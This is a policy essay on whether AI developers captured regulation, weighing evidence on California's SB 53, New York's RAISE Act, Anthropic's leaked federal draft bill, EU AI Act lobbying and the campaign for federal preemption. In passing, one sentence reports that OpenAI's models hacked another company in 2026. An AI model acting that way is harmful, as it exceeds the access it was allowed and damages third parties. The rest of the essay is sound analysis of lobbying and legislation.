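The removal of outside audits, which the signed law does not require, is the change that most needs explaining. On 16 July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 9 to 0 for a version of the bill that included them, despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). From 2030, auditors would have checked each year whether large developers were following their own plans. The committee's analysis explains that the audits put into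 practice the experts' advice on third-party assessment.

The expert report explains much of what is in SB 53, but not the omission of audits. On that point the final law was weaker than the experts' advice, although critics might have suspected them of favoring industry because Li had worked for Google and opposed SB 1047. Newsom's office may have wanted the audits removed, or legislators may have doubted that there would be enough competent auditors by 2030. Companies may also have asked privately for the removal. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records further amendments on 2 and 5 September. According to a CalMatters transcript, Adam Billen of Encode testified that the last round came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders", whom he did not name in that remark.

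Losing the audit requirement would matter to someone worried about weak rules, because a developer can now break its own plan without any independent auditor checking. Critics of regulatory burdens would reply that an audit cannot make a poor plan safe and might become an expensive formality. Comparing the number of broken commitments found at audited and unaudited developers could settle part of this disagreement.

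In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter of 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to let developers satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had said it would sign. In a summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation without improving safety. Granting the request would have helped the code's signatories more than Meta, which had refused to sign.

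California gave OpenAI only a small part of what it asked for. As passed, SB 53 lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, but following the EU code does not exempt a developer from the law. Legislators also had reasons to make this concession that don't depend on OpenAI's influence. Reporting the same incident twice would serve no purpose, and they expected Congress to try again to override state AI laws, which gave them a reason to make SB 53 compatible with a federal standard.

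Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, after its models had hacked another company, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It now argues that states should adopt compatible protections that could later become a national standard, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 9 September it endorsed four California bills, including one to require independent risk assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026, lists all four).

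OpenAI may have changed its position because it learned from the accident or because it wanted to repair its reputation. The reversal weakens the argument that independent checks are an unreasonable burden, since a company that would have to undergo them now supports them. The reversal does not show who removed the audits from SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to substantial amendments.

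The bill became weaker in two stages. It originally required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed both provisions before the June vote. The June version still prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Hochul and the legislators replaced much of it with wording close to SB 53. They dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But they created an office to oversee developers and kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which MultiState had contrasted with California's 15 days.

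In June, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Gounardes answered that it did not apply to small companies. The later cut in fines matches Clark's complaint, but so would almost any compromise between a governor who wanted a milder law and legislators who wanted a stricter one. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result in December and continued to ask for a federal law. Google and Meta belong to trade associations that opposed strict state rules, but the associations' general objections do not show which clauses either company wanted to change.

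California's example is a strong rival explanation. Once SB 53 had become law, New York could copy rules that developers were already preparing to follow. The federal threat may also have mattered. Days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a law like California's might have seemed easier to defend. Because companies wanted consistent rules too, their pressure would have led to much the same text as California's example or the federal threat. The drafts that Hochul's office exchanged with legislators, and whatever companies sent to her staff that autumn, could help distinguish the three explanations.

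People who worry about weak rules will see the loss of the ban as a serious retreat, while those who worry about regulatory burdens will see it as the removal of a vague prohibition that might have delayed useful models. The second group would also say that matching California's law saved developers from learning two sets of rules.

### Grading the three bills

The strongest charge of capture in each case is that industry weakened the rules. The grades below apply Carpenter and Moss's three-part test to that charge.

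| Bill | Model of the public interest | Shift toward the industry | Industry action, intent and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Fair: the legislature chose a safety law, but the governor who rejected it was elected too | Strong for someone who fears weak rules; none for someone who fears burdens | Strong for the August amendments, which never took effect; weak to fair for the veto |
| SB 53 | Good on audits, because the experts' advice provides an independent standard | Fair: the bill lost its audits but gained many other duties | Weak: companies objected, but the cause of the deletion is unknown |
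| RAISE Act | Fair: the June text shows what the legislature wanted, but legislators agreed to the changes | Strong on the ban and the fines, for someone who fears weak rules | Weak: companies criticised the bill, but nothing ties their requests to the new text |

None of the three meets the whole standard. The clearest evidence of influence concerns amendments to a bill that never became law, and the most consequential decision, the veto, has too many plausible causes. The assessment also depends on the baseline. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 and its own July version, but stricter than no law, which is what California had before.

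The evidence is weaker for the opposite charge, that companies used these laws to keep out competitors. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small rival does not have to publish a safety plan. The law may still be a nuisance to a company about to cross that threshold, but it no longer includes the audits, which would probably have been its most expensive requirement.

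### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation does not fit the timeline. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. California's Senate approved it 32 to 1, two months before Anthropic sent its letter asking for a narrower bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only when the bill was nearly finished, and one of its founders criticised the RAISE Act shortly after it passed. OpenAI counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and many of them dealt with subjects, such as deepfakes, that have little to do with Anthropic's proposals.

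Anthropic had some influence on the ideas behind these laws. In 2023 it published what it describes as the industry's first policy of matching safety measures to a model's abilities, and all three bills required developers to write something similar. Its endorsement may also have made SB 53 easier to sign, because it weakened the argument that no developer could operate under the law. Wiener's office consulted people in the technology industry before he introduced SB 1047, so private advice could have mattered too. If early emails showed that Anthropic had proposed the bill or supplied its first draft, Sacks's claim should be reconsidered.

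Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored SB 53, and the governor's office helped refine it. The related claim that AI companies wrote the bill to suit themselves is therefore wrong about who wrote it. A committee added audits over the industry's objections, and California refused most of what OpenAI asked for in August 2025.

But the claim is partly right about the content. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 writes into law commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Companies also decide what goes into their safety plans. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said the bill was based on developers defining their own protocols, publishing them and then having to follow them. A developer can therefore reduce its obligations by promising less, although the law requires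 it to address certain subjects and the public can read the plan. Comparing plans published before the law took effect with later versions would show whether developers are promising less.

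## What does Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law show?

In the state cases, much of the missing evidence was what companies had sent to officials in private. One such text became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety law. Anthropic had written the confidential draft and was circulating it to congressional offices.

### What the draft would have required

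Under the draft, the Commerce Department would supervise frontier developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how this would work. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

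The government could stop the release or use of a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

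The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The laws it would override include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the company's Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. The framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the five companies that meet these criteria.

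### How the draft differs from Anthropic's published policy

Because Anthropic had already published what it thought the law should be, anyone can check Cimino's description of the draft as a translation.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluators | Publish standards, explore licensing, and stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators | Evaluators certify themselves, with no standards or licensing |
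| Paying evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; consider a common fund | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, too little access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who decides | Several options, including temporary emergency measures that lapse unless a court upholds them | A federal court, without deference to the department or the evaluators |
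| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered at least once a year and may have wider rulemaking powers | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| State laws | No preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Preemption of state laws on frontier AI, and no state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

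Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The framework lists enforcement through the courts as one option and allows that policymakers might begin with a lighter approach. Under the framework, the government would develop standards and licensing for evaluators over time, so a first bill could omit them.

But the draft would not let the department add them later, and it would still override state laws. The framework allows preemption only in return for a rigorous federal regime. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, also called for a power to block models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If he is right, the draft contradicts the company's published position on the point that matters most for safety.

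The draft also changed the grounds for blocking. The framework would let an agency act if an evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The draft would require the department to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and show that the risk was imminent. Suppose experts estimate that a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year, but nobody can point to a plot or a date. A court could easily find this risk significant but not imminent.

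Cimino answered that the thresholds came directly from California law. The numbers did, but California uses them for a different purpose. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers developers must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft used the same numbers to limit when the government could intervene. A threshold that works well for deciding what goes into a safety plan may be much too high for deciding when to stop a model.

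### Anthropic's explanation

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's statement at length. According to Cimino, Anthropic had been promoting its framework for months and policymakers wanted to know what it might look like as a bill, so the company shared the draft with a few offices already working on the subject. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing were too new to turn into legislative language.

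He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised that Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also agreed that the bar for blocking must not be so high that the government never uses the power. But he defended giving courts a meaningful standard to apply, and he did not promise a specific change.

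On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that Anthropic had made mistakes in the process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He described the document as less than a formal bill, said he had not read it, and said his team had gone beyond its intended task. A transcript would be better evidence than this paraphrase, since a lot depends on what he thought the task was.

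The two accounts agree that the offices asked first. They are harder to reconcile on the content, because a team that only translated an agreed policy would not have exceeded its task. Perhaps Amodei wanted a few sample clauses and got a nearly complete bill. He also had reason to distance himself from the text, which had embarrassed the company. Emails from the offices and the instructions to the drafting team could show whether both accounts are accurate.

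If Amodei never read the draft, it is weak evidence of his personal motives. It is still evidence about Anthropic, because lobbyists act for their company when they give Congress a text, and legislators would have had no reason to doubt that the draft was the company's position.

### Too hard on rivals or too easy on everyone?

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Most of the detailed criticism came from people who want stricter rules. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July.

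The FRONTIER Act also overrides state laws on frontier AI, but it requires evaluators to hold a license. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, annual reports to Congress on whether evaluators remain independent of the industry, and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders against a developer. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), limits this emergency power to an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The two proposals therefore differ more over whether the government can act before a judge agrees than over whether a danger must be close.

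Cimino compared the draft's procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that even workplace law lets officials obtain a temporary court order without notifying the employer. His argument is strong for a model that could escape or help build a weapon within days, but weaker if officials are likely to abuse the power, a possibility he also takes seriously.

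Nathan Calvin of Encode objected to another clause, which told the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than it seems, because the department would already have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and a judge would be unlikely to forget that. Still, a developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had listed only the harms an order would cause.

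Huxiu argued that the draft would protect the leading developers because they already have safety teams and reporting systems, while a newcomer that crossed the thresholds would have to pay for all of these at once. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* had made a similar argument in June against a proposal for mandatory audits, which it called a "textbook regulatory moat".

These criticisms conflict when they concern the same clause. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators who needed no license would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. If so, the audits would protect nobody and would be too easy to keep new competitors out of the market. Only a demanding audit could keep them out, and it would be harder to dismiss as a formality. Critics could still argue that other duties would burden newcomers, such as the draft's security requirements,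 which Hashim considers better than those in the FRONTIER Act, but they would need to show that a developer of that size could safely do with less security.

Huxiu also saw the clause that stopped other agencies from suspending models as self-protection. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection. Besides its dispute with the Pentagon, it had received a White House order under export control law to cut off foreign users of two of its models, and it withdrew both from all users to comply (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). But Cimino maintained that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, the clause would not have prevented that order. The clause would also have protected OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to gain on rivals.

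### What the draft reveals about intent

The draft proves that Anthropic tried to shape federal law. Almost any company with a policy team does that, so the more useful evidence is any part of the draft that departs from the company's public position or gives the company an advantage that the draft's stated aim does not require.

The draft's treatment of evaluators is evidence against the charge of entry-barrier capture. Strict mandatory evaluation would have burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, which had already committed to embedded evaluators. Yet the draft it circulated would have let rivals hire an undemanding evaluator. Anthropic may have thought of embedded evaluators too late to include them, but it had been recommending standards for evaluators since June.

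The evidence for an attempt at corrosive capture is better. The framework can serve as the model of the public interest because it is specific enough to dispute and Anthropic has little ground to object to being held to it. By that standard, the draft moved toward developers' interests on evaluators, blocking, rulemaking and state law. At least three explanations are possible, but none fits every clause.

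Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. He quotes a post from the day after the leak in which Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear would explain why the draft relied on courts and gave the department so little discretion, but not why it stopped state legislatures and state courts from suspending models, since Anthropic's trouble had been with the White House and the Pentagon.

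Anthropic may also have been trying to win votes. Cimino said that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any law that did not constrain regulation. That could explain the draft's preemption but not its self-certified evaluators, because the FRONTIER Act combined preemption with licensing and still attracted sponsors from both parties.

The remaining possibility is that Anthropic wanted lighter rules for itself than it had asked for in public. That would explain most of the departures, but it fits less well with the parts of the draft that were stricter than the FRONTIER Act, including those on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. These parts do not rule out self-interest, because a company could accept duties it already met while weakening the government's power to stop its products.

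The departures are therefore moderately good evidence that Anthropic gave its own freedom more weight in private than in public. They are much weaker evidence that it knowingly sought a harmful law, because an executive who feared a vindictive government might sincerely think the draft safer for everyone. Earlier versions of the text would help explain why the draft omits licensed evaluators. If Anthropic's first version included them and a congressional office asked to remove them, the omission would look like a compromise, but it would be harder to excuse if no office had asked.

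Anthropic's next proposal to Congress will also be informative. In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A revised draft that turned these into enforceable duties would support the explanation that the first draft was a clumsy early attempt. If the essays kept getting stricter while the private drafts stayed weak, it would be reasonable to suspect that the essays were mainly for the public.

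### When is it improper to write a bill for a legislator?

Supplying the text of a bill is ordinary lobbying, and advocacy groups do it as well as companies. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted strict safety rules, published a complete bill. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill would have created a new federal agency to issue permits for the most dangerous systems, and barred anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from the agency's senior staff. Semafor reported that both AI developers and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on an unreleased Senate bill.

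Legislators have good reasons to ask lobbyists for draft text. Legislative offices are small, and a proposal often sounds better as a principle than as a clause. Many people would agree that "governments should be able to block dangerous models" but disagree about who must prove the danger, and to whom. A lobbyist who writes the clause has to answer those questions. The leaked draft was useful to Anthropic's critics because the company had to make such choices in writing it, whereas in the framework it could list several options for blocking models without choosing among them.

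Whoever writes the first version still gains an advantage. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the consultant Mark Neely warns that regulated companies tend to set requirements they can meet, and asks who should "hold the pen". He says the most consequential drafting happens in the definitions and the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft supports this, since its headline numbers came from California and its most contentious choices were about what the department would have to prove in court.

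OpenAI's federal proposal had a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption of state law far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest depended on. A shared commercial interest is a natural explanation for why two rivals are both more definite about removing state rules than about building federal ones, though companies also know more about the state laws they already face than about institutions that do not exist yet.

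Giving a legislator draft text is improper when it deceives someone or replaces the legislator's own judgment. A company would act improperly if it lied about what a clause did, offered a reward for introducing it, or arranged for the legislator to conceal who wrote it. An office would be at fault if it copied the text without asking independent experts what it would change. Nothing public suggests that either happened with Anthropic's draft. The draft's confidentiality is a lesser concern, because offices often discuss unfinished bills in private, but it did delay the comparison with the framework. Anthropic did not promise to fix the preemption clause until outsiders had read it. Critics could examine such drafts sooner if offices published the ones they received from lobbyists.

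### Has the draft influenced anything?

Like the request for an antitrust waiver, the draft has not yet shifted policy, so it is at most an attempt at capture. If a later bill resembles it, investigators will need to check which parts match. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion would be almost no evidence of copying, because any legislator could have taken them from California. The instruction to decide "without deference" to the evaluators, or the list of harms that leaves out the harm of doing nothing, would be much stronger evidence, especially if the bill came from an office that had received the draft.

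A company can also influence policy by stopping a bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of influence than the leaked draft, because something in Congress changed. Whether it was an attempt at corrosive capture depends on whether Anthropic wanted a weaker bill than the senators offered, such as one without a power to stop its models, or a stricter one, such as one requiring licensed evaluators.

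## Is lobbying against AI rules better evidence of capture?

If Anthropic did hold up the Senate bill, nobody outside the talks knows whether it found the bill too strict or too weak. Other lobbying is easier to interpret because companies openly ask for fewer or lighter rules. If they succeed at the public's expense, that is corrosive capture, which Moss and Carpenter think is now probably more common than capture that creates barriers to entry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak rules than about barriers to competition.

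This is a reason to start out more suspicious of a company that fights a rule than of one that asks for it, but it proves nothing about any particular law. One of Moss and Carpenter's reasons was that few agencies still regulate a single industry, but the new laws on frontier developers do regulate a single industry, with only a few firms.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper with suggested wording to officials at the Commission and at the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. *Time* obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, and it became public the following year in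 *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

OpenAI mainly feared that the Act would treat models like GPT-3 as high-risk by default, because customers could put them to high-risk uses. France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, had proposed to exempt providers that prohibited such uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It wanted the exemption to go to providers that regularly checked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

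The table compares the company's requests with the Act that became law in 2024.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from high-risk duties if the provider prohibits high-risk uses and guards against misuse | Models are not high-risk by default, but they have duties of their own, and the most powerful need safety evaluations and incident reports |
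| Drop a proposal to class generators of realistic text and deepfakes as high-risk, and rely on labelling | Proposal dropped; labelling duties apply |
| Allow safety improvements without a new official assessment | No general exemption for safety improvements |
| Exempt low-risk uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Broad categories remain, but systems that do not materially influence decisions are mostly exempt |
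| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | Adopted, with conditions |

The outcome matched OpenAI's requests on several points. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for," after the proposal on realistic text and deepfakes was dropped. But that proposal came from committees of the European Parliament, while OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. The company may have lobbied members of Parliament separately, and records of any such contacts would be better evidence than the match between its request and the result.

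Perrigo also describes Parliament's position of June 2023 as the final text, although Parliament and the Council still had months of negotiation left. The Council, which did receive the paper, kept the sentence about expected misuse in its position of December 2022. OpenAI therefore failed at first to change the clause it had discussed most carefully, and negotiators later replaced the whole approach.

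Others had wanted much of what OpenAI sought. In a 2020 white paper quoted in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), the Commission had proposed judging risk by an application's sector and intended use. The Czech government suggested letting the Commission shorten the high-risk list, and OpenAI welcomed the idea two months later. Microsoft and Google had lobbied against putting the heaviest duties on companies that build general-purpose models. Their lobbying makes OpenAI's influence harder to isolate, but it doesn't weaken the charge against the industry as a whole.

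In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules for the models underlying products like ChatGPT and preferred codes of conduct, but the final law kept the binding rules. France had a national developer, Mistral, to protect. Birhane and colleagues point out that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

Whether policy shifted away from the public interest depends on the starting point. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the final Act is stricter on OpenAI than the proposal was. The Act is lighter than a law that treated every such model as high-risk, but that might have been a bad law, because using a chatbot to reject job applicants can do harm that using it to tidy up a job advertisement cannot. But employers cannot repair a fault in the model, which is a good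 reason to put some duties on the developer, as the Act does.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers. His article contrasts the paper with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation in 2023. The contrast is weak evidence of insincerity, because Altman was asking for oversight of the most powerful systems, and a company can want that without wanting its image generator classed as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair as a description of the clause on misuse, since OpenAI's wording would have made its checks a legal condition of the exemption. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the remark, but it is harder to reconcile with his support for regulation.

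### Who wanted the Act delayed?

The EU later postponed a large part of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay is a clear shift in policy because the people these systems judge will wait longer for protection.

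There is also good evidence that companies asked for the delay. According to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, American technology companies had led the lobbying until July 2025, when the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus and Mistral, joined in and requested a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal* that the Commission wanted to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

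Governments had also asked for a delay. IAPP reports that Poland raised the idea of a pause in June 2025 and that the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. According to Verdict (2025), US diplomats lobbied against the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

The best rival explanation is that the rules were not ready to apply. The bodies writing the Act's technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE made this argument in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), adding that several countries had not finished setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The association has an obvious interest, but anyone can check the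 missed deadlines.

The companies' failed requests help to separate the explanations. The Sun Malaysia reported that the 46 executives also wanted to pause the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, after the Commission had published a code of practice explaining how to meet them. A trade body that represents Google, Apple and Meta also wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold above which a model faces extra safety duties. It complained in Al Jazeera's *EU moves to ease AI, privacy rules amid pressure from Big Tech* (2025) that the Commission's proposal had not changed the threshold. The EU thus delayed the duties that lacked guidance but not those that had it, which fits the practical explanation better than capture by frontier developers.

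The practical explanation is weaker, though, if company employees on the standards committees slowed the work down, because the industry then helped to create the reason for the delay. Minutes of those committees could show who raised objections and whether the objections were sound. The Commission's internal papers from July to November 2025 would also help to show why it changed its mind in those months, since the second missed deadline, the executives' letter and American pressure all came at about the same time.

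The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared companies' requests with the Commission's proposals clause by clause. In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), they say they trace the industry's "fingerprints" on the changes, which also affect privacy law. Such matches are a good way to choose which clauses to investigate. Establishing influence would also require knowing which requests the Commission rejected and who else had made the ones it accepted.

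Elected politicians then approved the delay. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that a majority in Parliament favored it, and Parliament and the Council gave final approval in June. They also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), so not all the amendments favored the industry. If companies did cause the delay against the public interest, the capture would be weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense, because the rules are still due to take effect. The remedy would be to keep to the new dates.

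### The campaign to override state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google openly urged the White House to support federal preemption of state rules on advanced AI. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, with no federal safety law to replace them. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Developers were not united, since Anthropic had opposed the ban. The vote is strong evidence that the companies that wanted preemption did not control the Senate.

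Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress again declined. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that federal agencies cannot do so on their own either. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws by implication. By late November, Congress had still not passed a preemption statute,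 and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) had found that states were regulating AI more.

Colorado is the best candidate for a real change in policy. Its 2024 AI Act required precautions against discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

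The lawsuits may have had less effect than their timing suggests, because Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. Companies also lobbied for that postponement, so the industry may have influenced the earlier decision more than the later one. Legislators' emails from the spring of 2026 could show whether they were mainly worried about losing in court or had already decided to rewrite the law.

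Proposals in Congress have become less favorable to companies. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined preemption with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

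On 19 November, Trahan went further and proposed that the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, should set a floor, so that states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves her chances. Companies would get much less from a floor than they asked for in 2025, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

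Preemption is corrosive only if it leaves the public with less protection than it would otherwise have. The 2025 ban would probably have done so, since it offered nothing in exchange. A strict federal law might protect people in all fifty states better than a few state laws do now, even if companies also prefer it.

### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, had investments that preemption could affect. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, including at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some of these investments. The December 2025 executive order directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal law overriding state AI laws.

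Sacks's spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said he had followed the rules for part-time officials, that government ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that the job had cost him money. Sacks wrote that his side had rebutted the accusations in detail but that the newspaper had printed only fragments of the answers.

Sacks's investments do not make his charge against Anthropic false. They matter more to the preemption campaign, where he was using public power and not just stating an opinion. Even so, their existence is weak evidence that they changed the policy, because Trump had promised lighter regulation of AI before he appointed Sacks and would probably have found another adviser who agreed. The waivers are easier to criticize, because a government can forbid such conflicts of interest without proof of favoritism.

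### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

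Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026, and he lost to Micah Lasher. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives the result as 39.1 per cent to 35.0. Bores would have won if slightly more than 2 per cent of the voters had switched to him from Lasher, so the advertising could have decided the race.

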